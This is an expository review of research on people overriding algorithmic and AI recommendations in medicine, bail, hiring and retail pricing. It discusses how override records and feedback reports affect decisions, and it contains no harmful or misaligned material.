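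Part of the trouble was that the software in Seoul didn't ask doctors why they were overriding an alert. Asking helps, but an assessor must then decide whether to believe the answer. One of the most common reasons in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed was "will monitor". In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, doctors appropriately overrode just over two-thirds of the alerts, but they did what they said they would in less than two-thirds of those cases. An assessor who accepts the stated reason will therefore give many doctors a better record than one who checks whether the promised follow-up, such as a blood test, took place.

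The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on the assessors' criteria. Two of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review covered drug-interaction alerts in intensive care in the second half of 2016. Assessors judged 82% of the overrides appropriate in one study and none in the other. Doctors may have behaved differently in the two studies, but probably not differently enough to explain the whole gap.

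The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with medical images, which seem more objective. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people each judged 27 images with an AI's help. The researchers then compared the original answer key with a new one from independent radiologists, which differed on five images. On three of these, the new key changed 101 cases of agreeing with the AI from over-reliance to appropriate reliance. On the other two, 51 cases changed the opposite way. Anyone who received a personal record would have got different advice under each key for the same behavior.

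### Thirteen clinicians and an AI that diagnoses ears

Overriding a good diagnostic AI is very different from overriding an alert. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested three professors of otology (ear medicine), five senior residents and five junior residents. Each classified 100 photographs of eardrums as showing a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, they classified the same photographs again with an AI's answers in view. The AI was right on 95 of the 100.

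| | Alone | With the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% |

The AI helped every group, but no group did as well as the AI alone. The 13 clinicians made 1,300 assessments, and their first answer differed from the AI's in 499 of them. They later accepted the AI's answer in 395 of those cases and were right in 95.9% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 31.7%.

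With three possible answers, a success rate of 31.7% doesn't prove that the clinicians should have followed the AI, because both could have been wrong. Yi and colleagues don't report how often the AI was right in the rejected cases, but their other figures allow a close estimate. The AI's five errors each came up 13 times, so it was wrong in 65 assessments. Combining that with the published counts of diagnoses that changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, gives the last row of this table:

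| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected the AI's answer | 26 | 30 | 48 | 104 |
| Clinician right | 11 | 14 | 8 | 33 |
| AI right | 13 or 14 | 10 to 16 | 32 to 40 | 64 to 69 |

(The ranges for the residents are wide because Yi and colleagues give one of the necessary counts only for all 13 clinicians together.)

The junior residents would learn from this record that they should almost always follow the AI. The professors and senior residents would learn that when they rejected the AI's answer, they were right about as often as it was, so their overrides did little harm. Each professor had only about nine of these cases, too few to draw conclusions about any one of them.

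But the table leaves out many overrides because it includes only cases in which the clinician disagreed with the AI at the first reading. In another 33 cases, the clinician gave the same correct answer as the AI at the first reading, then chose a wrong one at the second, when the AI's answer was on the screen. Yi and colleagues think these changes reflect clinicians' inconsistency over three months, not an effect of the AI. They are probably right, but an ordinary override record would include all 33 because it compares the final decision with the AI's recommendation.

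The formula from the 1,000-case example gives the full count. The AI was right in 285 of the professors' 300 assessments and the professors were right in 269, so they must have made 16 more bad overrides than good ones. They made 11 good ones, so they made 27 bad ones. The same calculation gives 14 to 17 good and 20 to 23 bad overrides for the senior residents, and 8 to 10 good and 50 to 52 bad for the junior residents. On this fuller record, the professors' overrides look much worse than before, and about half of their bad ones came from inconsistency rather than settled disagreement with the AI. Telling a professor to trust the AI more might fix that, but so might telling them to look at each photograph for longer, since the median time was three seconds.

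The clinicians were also selective about when they followed the AI. They switched to its answer about 85% of the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong (RAIR), and kept their own answer about 70% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong (RSR). Both figures are rough, because the clinicians gave their first answers three months earlier and may have answered differently on the day even without the AI.

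Telling professors that they did worse than the AI calls for caution, because the comparison favored the AI. The two otologists who supplied the answers counted as correct for these photographs also labeled the photographs that the AI learned from, which gave it an advantage in matching their opinions. Any photograph on which the two disagreed was thrown out, so the test excluded the doubtful cases in which another expert's judgment might have been most useful.

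An emergency doctor in Seoul was right in 96% of overrides of alerts, while a junior resident diagnosing ear conditions was right in about one in six overrides of an AI's diagnosis. Doctors who have spent years dismissing poor alerts may bring the same habit to a diagnostic AI that deserves more attention. A record that combined the two kinds of override would not help them, because the many good overrides of alerts would hide the bad overrides of diagnoses.

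### Reports on scans that the software advised against

Nobody in those studies showed the clinicians their results. *Effects of Performance Feedback Reports on Adherence to Evidence-Based Guidelines* (Raja, Ip and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomized trial that tested such feedback with 43 emergency physicians at one hospital. When a physician ordered a CT scan for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, software checked the order against the result of a blood test and the Wells criteria, a points score for how likely a clot is. The physician could still go ahead with the scan if the patient didn't meet the guideline.

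About half of the physicians then received a report by email every three months. It showed how often their scans had followed the guideline, how many scans they ordered per 1,000 patients and what share of the scans found a clot, each beside anonymous figures for their colleagues. It also listed the patients they had scanned against the guideline, so they could look up the charts.

| | Reports, before | Reports, after | No reports, before | No reports, after |
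| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scans that followed the guideline | 78.3% | 85.2% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 20.2 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Scans that found a clot | 11.2% | 13.1% | 11.6% | 11.2% |

Physicians who received reports went against the guideline in 70 of 474 scans, down from 118 of 544 the year before. That drop was significant, but the changes in the number of scans and the share that showed a clot were not. Raja and colleagues also compared a sample of orders with the physicians' notes and found no sign that physicians had entered false data to improve their figures.

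The trial showed that reports reduce overrides, but not that they improve decisions. Decisions may have improved, though. The group that received reports found 62 clots in the second year and 61 in the first, with 70 fewer scans and slightly fewer patients. If that wasn't luck, the physicians had mostly given up scans that would have found nothing. But the figures cover only patients who had a scan, so a physician who stopped scanning doubtful patients would get a better report even if some of them had clots.

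The report also didn't show how often the physician's overrides had found a clot, as an override record would. That figure would be useful because some overrides do find clots. According to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces use of CT for pulmonary embolism*, a later study of hospital inpatients found clots in 18.3% of scans when doctors followed the software and in 14.2% when they overrode it. Whether 14.2% is high enough to justify a scan depends on how bad it is to miss a clot and how many of those clots the blood test would have revealed first.

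Whether an override counts as an error also depends on which guideline is used. AuntMinnie's *Why are doctors overriding CT guidelines for PE patients?* describes a study in which 25% of emergency scans went against one version of the Wells criteria, 37.3% against another version and 34.4% against a different score. Only 21.7% went against all three. More than a third of the scans that went against the second version were acceptable under at least one of the others, so a physician who ordered one could fairly object to a report that called it an error.

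### What reports to clinicians usually achieve

Raja and colleagues' trial is one of many studies of what is known in medicine as audit and feedback, which means measuring clinicians' work against a standard and telling them the result. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, released the latest version of its *Audit and feedback* review in 2026. It covers 292 randomized trials published up to June 2020, most of them about prescribing or ordering tests.

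The median effect was small, a rise of 2.7 percentage points in the share of cases in which clinicians followed the standard, compared with clinicians who received no feedback. The middle half of the results ranged from no gain to a gain of 8.6 points, so at least a quarter showed no improvement or a decline. In an analysis that gave larger trials more weight, the average gain was 6.2 points. The gap between Raja and colleagues' two groups widened by about 8.5 points, which makes theirs one of the more successful reports.

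Feedback worked better when it covered the individual clinician instead of a team, compared them with the best performers or a set target, and came with a specific plan for improvement. It also worked better when a respected colleague delivered it and the clinician could discuss it. Comparing clinicians with the average of all their peers made no clear difference. Repeated reports worked less well than single ones, although Cochrane's reviewers had expected them to work better. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain them.

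Much of this fits the experience of the Western Region's weather forecasters, who improved when their scores came with rankings and advice. It also suggests that a score alone, such as "right in 11 of 26 overrides", is weak feedback because it includes no plan for improving.

The trials have an important limit as evidence about overrides, because each measured how much feedback increased a practice the researchers already knew they wanted, such as prescribing fewer antibiotics. Clinicians who followed the standard in every case would score 100%. Overriding has no such standard, because the right response to the model varies from case to case. If a hospital defined "desired practice" as following the AI, an excellent audit and feedback program would teach clinicians to defer to it. The hospital could instead set the target as good overrides minus bad ones and compare clinicians with the colleagues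 who do best on that measure, who might not be those with the fewest overrides.

Feedback can also do harm. In 1996, the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi published a review of 607 measured effects of feedback on performance in many kinds of work. The average effect was positive, at about 0.4 standard deviations, but more than a third of the effects were negative. Some of those negative effects must be due to chance, since small studies of a modest benefit will sometimes find a negative effect. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works better when it directs attention to the task than when it directs attention to the self. If their theory is right, telling a junior resident that only 8 of their 48 overrides were right may make them think about their own competence, and they may learn more about eardrums by seeing the photographs from the 40 wrong overrides again.

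### A lower override rate as the goal

Some researchers treat a falling override rate as success in itself. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new scoring system cut overrides of an AI's diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29% in 6,689 heart and circulation cases, but no clinician accepted or overrode a diagnosis in the study.

A language model read old hospital records, gave a diagnosis, stated how confident it was and rated how clearly it had explained itself. A formula then combined the stated confidence with the length of the diagnosis and its similarity to the one that doctors had recorded at the time. If the total fell below a threshold, the researchers counted the diagnosis as overridden. For diagnoses with the highest rating for clarity, the rule was

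$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{confidence} + 0.3 \times \text{similarity} + 0.2 \times \text{length}$$

with a threshold of 0.55. Suppose the confidence score is 0.9, the length is ideal (a score of 1), and the similarity is 0.1, the lowest value that the system allows. The total is 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.68, so the diagnosis passes, although it has almost nothing in common with what the doctors wrote.

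Adjusting the weights, thresholds and other parts of the system lowered the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%. Yu and colleagues say they tried to balance rejecting wrong diagnoses against keeping right ones, and they plan to compare the system with real physicians' overrides. But they report only override rates, not how often the accepted diagnoses were right. Calculating the similarity score also requires the doctors' diagnosis, which a clinician seeing a new patient doesn't have yet.

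Even a real fall in overrides of this size would not always be good. It would be seriously harmful with the alerts in Seoul, where 96% of overrides were right.

### Finding out how a diagnosis turned out

Clinicians sometimes learn the correct diagnosis from a later scan, an operation or a colleague. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for lung clots in an American hospital system, before and after it introduced an AI that flags likely clots. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in its first year and 12% by the second, and the rate then stayed about the same. Feedback from later scans, operations and colleagues might explain the drop.

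Radiologists may have seen that the flagged patients usually did have clots and learned to take the flags seriously, or they may have just stopped disputing them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the data fit both explanations. To tell them apart, one would have to know whether most of the rejections that disappeared were wrong. Deaths among patients stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring but is little evidence of whether individual rejections were right.

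The change also varied between radiologists. After years of using the AI, some still rejected half of its flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. They can't all have been responding correctly to the same AI, unless their skills or their patients differed a great deal. Ordinary experience doesn't seem to teach people to trust an AI to the same degree, at least when they read an average of about 5 to 10 such scans a month, as these radiologists did.

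Later scans give radiologists limited feedback on their overrides. Among 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI reading, only 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI didn't detect, 54% of the follow-up scans showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the AI. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the clot may have been real and gone by the second scan, since a patient with that diagnosis would normally get blood thinners. A radiologist who took each clear scan as proof of a mistake would learn to stop making some of the most valuable overrides.

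As with bail and loans, the decision affects the outcome used to check it. The radiologist's diagnosis changes the treatment, which changes the later scan. When the radiologist dismisses a flag, the patient may never have another scan. Feedback on diagnoses is more trustworthy when it comes from a test that doesn't depend on the treatment, such as a tissue sample taken soon after the diagnosis.

### Eight radiologists who saw their record

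In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closest to giving clinicians an override record for an AI. Eight practicing radiologists from the United States and Europe looked for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans, and the researchers had tissue samples for every test case. In the first study, each radiologist judged 75 patients alone, then saw the AI's answer and made a final diagnosis.

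At least a month later, the radiologists returned for a second study. Each first saw a page showing how often they had disagreed with the AI, how often they had changed their minds after seeing its answer, and how many of those changes were right or wrong. It also gave accuracy, sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) and specificity (the share of patients without cancer correctly cleared) for the radiologist alone, the AI alone and the two together. The radiologists had to answer a question about these figures before continuing. They then judged 100 patients, half of them from the first study.

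In the first study, the radiologists did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone, because they rejected too much of its advice. After seeing their records, they followed the AI more often, but neither their accuracy nor their ability to separate cancer from other cases improved significantly. This is consistent with the feedback having made them defer somewhat more without teaching them when to do so.

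The design can't confirm that, however. In the second study, the radiologists saw the AI's answer immediately, without first making their own diagnosis. This change might have led them to follow the AI more often even without seeing a record, and there was no comparison group to separate the two effects. The lack of a first diagnosis also makes it impossible to calculate RSR or RAIR. With only eight radiologists, the study could easily have missed a modest gain.

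The record counted the radiologists' disagreements with the AI but didn't sort them by direction or by any feature of the scan. Sensitivity and specificity don't make up for this, because they divide patients by whether they have cancer, which the radiologist doesn't know yet. A radiologist could have learned from the record that the AI was better overall, but not whether to trust their own judgment about small lesions, for example.

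The radiologists probably had something to learn, because Chen and colleagues found that a majority vote among them, each working with the AI, could beat the AI alone. They therefore had useful knowledge as a group, though each used it poorly. Showing each radiologist the cases in which colleagues had rightly overruled the AI might teach them more than a summary of their own mistakes.

Other researchers would use the record differently. Radiology Today reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI, and his colleagues favor measuring how a particular AI changes each radiologist's accuracy and using the result to decide whether and when that radiologist should get its help. This would work even if radiologists learned nothing from their records.

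No randomized trial seems to have shown clinicians their record against an AI and then measured their good and bad overrides. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and it lists feedback on the system's performance among the influences on that trust. But an override record also shows how well the clinician performs. Chen and colleagues' experiment could test the effect of the full record with fairly small changes. It would need more radiologists, with a random half shown their record, and a first diagnosis from everyone in both studies.

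## Records from courts and shops

Chen and colleagues' eight radiologists each judged 175 patients, while a bail judge decides hundreds of cases in a few years and a fashion chain's managers set hundreds of thousands of prices. Economists have used records of such decisions to work out whether overrides help, usually without showing the decision-makers the results. The clothing retailer Zara changed what its managers saw about their own results but did not score their overrides.

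### Comparing a judge with an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. A formula produced the score by assigning points for facts such as age at first arrest and earlier convictions. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended).

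An ordinary override record would overstate these judges' skill. The published figures imply that about 29% of the defendants they released against the algorithm's advice went on to misconduct, so a tally would show that 71% of these lenient overrides were right. But most defendants avoid misconduct no matter who decides, so that figure is weak evidence of skill. The tally would also leave out the harsh overrides, because a jailed defendant can't miss a court date.

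Angelova and colleagues used a different comparison. A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did, even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest. To set such preferences aside, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 80% who have the lowest risk scores:

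$$\text{cost of overrides} = \text{judge's misconduct rate} - \text{algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate}$$

Both rates are shares of the people released. The difference between them is zero for a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, however strict or lenient she is. If the difference is positive, she could have released just as many people with less misconduct.

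The court's files contain the judge's rate but not the algorithm's, because judges jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released. Angelova and colleagues estimated the algorithm's rate from differences between judges. The judges worked rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant got at a given time was close to random, and different judges saw similar defendants.

An example with invented numbers shows how that helps. Suppose defendants below some score make up 80% of the total. One judge releases 70% of this group, and 11% of those released commit misconduct. A second releases 80% of the group and sees 12% misconduct, and a third releases 90% and sees 13%. A straight line through the three points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. That is the misconduct rate to expect from releasing the whole group, which is what the algorithm would do if it released 80% of all defendants.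 If another judge also releases 80% of all defendants, but not the same ones, and sees 17% misconduct, her overrides have raised the misconduct rate by three percentage points.

Angelova and colleagues repeated this for a range of scores and connected the results, which gave them an algorithm's rate to compare with each judge's.

### What the method assumes

The method works only if judges receive comparable defendants. Angelova and colleagues checked this against the recorded facts about each case and found no imbalance within shifts. Without random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumed about the jailed defendants.

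The line also has to continue as expected up to a release rate of 100%. This requires little extrapolation for defendants with low scores, because some judges released nearly all of them, but more for the whole population. If judges released everyone, the estimated misconduct rate would be 14.7% with a straight line and 13.5% with a method that allows the line to curve. The main result hardly changed when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated best and worst cases for the remaining defendants.

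The last assumption is that judges are trying to do what the law asks. A judge who knowingly takes a risk to keep a parent at home would look unskilled by this measure. The researchers can't rule that out, but they got similar results when they counted only violent crimes, weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, or looked at groups of defendants separately.

### Ninety percent did worse

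Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offenses a year. The 90% estimate is the same in the version they published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

About 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery. If a judge released people at random, the expected misconduct rate would be 14.7% whatever share of them went free. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%. (Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the rate but not the number of offenses, since more people would have been free to commit them.)

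The 90% estimate is more precise than the 69% estimate, with a standard error of 6.1 points compared with 14.1. The true share of judges who did worse than a lottery could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. The researchers also compared the judges with a fairly simple formula. A more sophisticated algorithm that they built from the same facts would have beaten about 95% of the judges.

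The remaining 10% or so of judges did better than the algorithm they were using. In the terms of the 1,000-case example, these courts had type A cases, and a few judges were finding them.

### Who the better judges were

It is hard to say which judges those were. The average judge decided about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants. At a misconduct rate near 16%, the margin of error from chance alone for such a judge is about 3.2 points in either direction, which is wider than the average gap between judge and algorithm. For a judge with 100 cases, the smallest number in the study, the margin is about 8 points. Angelova and colleagues say the estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well an individual judge performs.

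The differences between judges are not just luck, though. The researchers scored 54 judges separately on the first and second halves of their cases, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.64 after an adjustment for chance. When a judge's first-half score predicted a rate one point above the algorithm's, the judge's second-half rate was on average 0.69 points above it. A court could use such scores to decide where training is most likely to help, but it would be wrong to tell a judge that she ranks 40th out of 62.

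To find out what the better judges had in common, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. They counted a judge as low-skill if she had at least a 90% chance of doing worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. Even a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse than the algorithm would therefore count as high-skill.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. Years of experience didn't predict which group a judge was in. This fits the idea that judges learn little from practice without feedback on how their decisions compare, although nobody tested that directly. Of eight traits, only a past career in law enforcement was significantly associated with skill, and judges with that background were less likely to be high-skill. With eight traits, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant by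 luck.

The groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people with an aggravating factor on file, which did predict it. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. Judges can recognize these kinds of case in advance, so feedback could name them. Telling a judge "You jail people from out of state more often than their risk justifies" would be far more useful than reporting an overall success rate.

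Some of the contrast between high-skill and low-skill judges arises because the researchers sorted judges by the same outcomes they then compared. Better prediction may not explain all of the remaining difference. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions, while low-skill judges more often set money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, part of the high-skill judges' advantage came from the conditions they set after deciding to release someone.

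Judges released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone who had been on pretrial release and now faced a charge of homicide or another serious violent crime. Release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though a different judge had usually released that person and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. The rate fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and did not fall among high-skill judges, though the difference between the two groups is only borderline significant. The extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct rates. Telling a judge that one of their own releases ended in a violent crime would probably have at least as strong an effect, which is a good reason to report outcomes in bulk.

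### Hiring against the test

Hiring managers' override rates predicted how well they did, unlike those of bail judges. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that had started giving job applicants an online test. The jobs were low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and hiring managers could override the rating. After a company introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This mattered because half of them left within about 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

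Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, or a red applicant while passing over a yellow or green one. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and vacancies. Otherwise, a manager with few green applicants would look more obedient than one with many.

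They then compared the 445 managers with others at the same location. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, or about a week less for a typical worker. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should instead have hired better people.

Like a bank that never sees how a rejected borrower would have behaved, these companies couldn't observe the applicants they turned away. But managers sometimes passed over an applicant and hired them a month or more later. Hoffman and colleagues used these late hires as a stand-in:

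| Hired first, as an exception | Passed over, then hired later | How much longer the later hire stayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow | Green | 4% (could be chance) |
| Red | Yellow | 12% |
| Red | Green | 14% |

Managers who hired a red applicant first were usually making a mistake, but choosing yellow applicants over green ones did little or no clear harm. Managers would see this difference in an override record that sorted exceptions by color.

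The data didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant had turned down an offer. The results held up when the researchers looked only at groups with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy. They also considered whether managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but produce more. At the companies that measured output per hour, people hired by managers who made many exceptions were no more productive.

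These managers had little chance to learn from their exceptions because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving them more feedback about how their hires turned out, though the study didn't test this. A company could give that feedback much sooner than a bank could report how a loan turned out, because half of new workers left within about three months.

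### Where merchants' overrides paid

Researchers studying courts and hiring had to infer what would have happened if people had followed the model. A company can test this by following the model in some places and its staff in others.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one such experiment at a car parts retailer. A data-driven tool recommended removing some products from some stores, and the retailer's merchants could keep them. For each product, the company followed the tool in a small, randomly chosen share of the stores and let the merchants' decision stand in the rest. The difference in profit between the two groups of stores therefore measures the effect of letting merchants overrule the tool.

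The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products in the growth stage, when sales are still climbing, but lowered it for mature and declining products. The tool learned from past sales, so it was presumably weakest on products with little sales history, while a merchant might know that a new car model was about to need a certain part.

This is the clearest real example of the pattern in the 1,000-case table. A sensible merchant who was shown only the 5.77% figure would stop making the profitable overrides too.

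It also matters what people are allowed to change. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a test of a different arrangement at a chain selling spare parts, where merchants could adjust the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to decide how much to stock. Their adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average. Merchants who change the forecast add what they know without altering the rest of the calculation. This may be why the arrangement worked better, but the two experiments differ in other ways. The paper also shows that a more accurate forecast doesn't always bring more profit, so scoring merchants on accuracy, as in the demand planners' record, could reward the wrong adjustments.

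### Sorting overrides in advance

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets prices and managers can override it with a deeper discount. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the company blocked some of these overrides at random. Managers know about fashion trends that the algorithm can't detect, but they apply the same discount in every country, while the algorithm sets a price for each.

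Before the first experiment, the researchers used the algorithm's own forecasts to predict how each override would affect the profit margin. They took the half with the worst predictions, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection for 15 days. Where they did, prices were 30% higher, sales were 65% lower and profit was 237% higher. (The last figure is so large partly because some of these products would have lost money at the managers' prices, so the profit it is a percentage of was small.)

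The second experiment covered Zalando's whole range in eight countries for 13 days, and the researchers blocked overrides whether their predictions were good or bad. For the products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit didn't change significantly overall. Blocking the overrides with better predictions reduced profit, while blocking those with worse predictions seemed to increase it, although the increase could be due to chance.

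So the company could have told good overrides from bad ones in advance, using a number it already had. Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount, since stock that doesn't sell at full price may have to be sold for less later. Huelden and colleagues propose using the prediction to block bad overrides. They don't discuss showing it to managers, who might learn from it which of their ideas to drop. Blocking works immediately and doesn't depend on anyone learning, but the managers who are overruled will go on proposing the same discounts.

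### Zara's clearance prices

Zara tried to change its managers' behavior by changing the information they saw. At the end of each season, it holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks, and one manager in each country decides every week how far to cut prices. In 2008, the company tested an algorithm that recommends the prices expected to bring in the most revenue. The algorithm raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a two-country pilot. Zara then offered it to other countries and left the final decision to the managers, whose pay depended on revenue.

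Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analyzed seven clearance sales at Zara, the first in the winter of 2010. In that sale, managers accepted 61.0% of the algorithm's recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries, where another company ran them. When managers rejected a recommendation, they typically cut a price that the algorithm had recommended leaving unchanged.

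The managers seem to have followed an old rule of thumb of cutting the price of anything that wouldn't sell out before the sale ended. They overrode the algorithm more often, and by larger amounts, the longer an item was likely to take to sell out. But a retailer can sometimes earn more by keeping prices up and leaving some clothes unsold, even if an empty stockroom feels like success.

Zara changed the managers' screens twice. From the summer of 2011, the screens showed the clearance revenue so far divided by what the initial stock would have been worth at regular prices. This had no significant effect on how often managers accepted the recommendations. From the summer of 2012, the screens also showed the manager's own figure for the same products in the same week a year earlier. Acceptance in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points.

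Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think that managers couldn't interpret the revenue figure on its own. A manager who sees only 43 on a screen can't tell whether that is good, but one who also sees last year's 47 knows that something has gone wrong. This may help explain why Sieck and Arkes's graphs, which didn't show how well the equation had done, had so little effect.

Every country got both changes at the same time, which left no untouched group, so the researchers compared franchise countries with countries where Zara owned the stores. The managers of Zara's own stores had asked for the changes and helped design them, so the researchers treated the changes as new mainly to the franchises. Acceptance in the own-store countries stayed roughly level after each change, and by the end the franchises had caught up. If the new screens also influenced Zara's own managers, the 9.5-point estimate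 is too low. If something else happened to the franchises in the summer of 2012, it could be too high. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call these results preliminary.

They also sorted managers by how often they had accepted recommendations before the second change:

| Earlier acceptance | Change among franchise managers (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter | +15.3 |
| Second quarter | +5.5 |
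| Third quarter | 0.1 (could be chance) |
| Highest quarter | −4.7 |

Managers who had an unusually low or high rate in earlier sales would tend to move toward the average even without the new figure, as the people sorted by test score in *Knowing About Knowing* probably did. That can explain some of the spread in the table, though not the overall rise. The spread alone therefore doesn't show that the figure helped those who needed it most or freed the most obedient managers to use their own judgment.

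### Did the useful deviations go too?

Acceptance of the recommendations and the revenue measure both rose between the winter sales of 2010 and 2013. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca show this only in charts with the revenue figures hidden, and they don't estimate how much of the rise in revenue came from the new screens. A better season or a stronger economy could also have raised revenue. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who more often deviated from the recommendations earned less revenue, but their countries may have differed in other ways.

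Even a proven gain in revenue wouldn't show that managers had learned when to override the recommended prices, because simply accepting more of them could have produced the gain. Franchise managers at first changed about 54 of every 100 prices, and a 9.5-point rise in acceptance would lower that to about 44. The ten or so overrides that disappeared may all have been needless price cuts made only to clear the shelves, or some may have been good decisions.

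The researchers accept that managers sometimes know things the algorithm doesn't, such as a local trend or a special day. But they didn't score individual deviations, so they can't say whether deviations based on such knowledge persisted. Managers also didn't enter a price before seeing the recommendation, so measures like RSR and RAIR can't be calculated.

The new figure gives some reason to suspect general deference, because it told managers how their revenue compared with last year's, but not what the algorithm's prices would have earned or which of their deviations had paid off. A manager who fell behind last year's figure had a reason to try something else, and the algorithm's recommendation was on the screen. But the figure also drew attention away from unsold stock, which was behind many of the worst deviations, so it may have removed more of those than of the others. Zara could have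 found out by imposing the algorithm's price on a random share of the deviations, as Zalando did later.

### Scoring overrides and showing the score

Most of these studies either measured what overrides achieved or changed the information that people received:

| | What the researchers scored | What people learned about their results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angelova and colleagues | Each judge's overrides as a set | Nothing |
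| Hoffman and colleagues | Each manager's exceptions, on average | Nothing |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | All merchants' overrides, by product stage | Nothing |
| Huelden and colleagues | All managers' overrides, by predicted quality | Nothing |
| Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca | Only how often managers deviated | Their revenue, then last year's as well |

None of these studies scored single decisions as right or wrong. Even the bail study, which has the most detail about individuals, can show only that a judge's overrides did more harm than good overall.

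Employers of weather forecasters and demand planners scored the changes their staff made to forecasts and showed them the results. They could do this because a forecast doesn't affect the weather and mostly doesn't affect what customers buy, so anyone can check the original and changed forecasts against the same outcome. A judge who jails a defendant or a manager who cuts a price changes the outcome, so nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

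Dobbie and Yang, who worked on the bail study, have planned two court trials that come close to testing this. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*, registered an experiment in Texas that combined public report cards on judges with private feedback and personal tips. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions* says the experiment would involve about 50 judges in four counties, and those in the treatment group would get an email every month or two. Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Providing Feedback to Judges in Texas and New York*, registered a later version that would give each judge feedback on their past performance, including how many defendants they released and how many of those stayed out of trouble. Both trials are randomized and measure release and misconduct, but the registrations do not report results.

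The feedback in these trials is about a judge's decisions in general, not about overrides of an algorithm. Judges can also raise the share of released defendants who behave well by releasing fewer people, and only the safest, a problem the bail study's method was designed to avoid. Showing judges how the algorithm would have done at their own release rate would remove that incentive, but with 600 cases per judge, the comparison would be too uncertain for many of them to act on.

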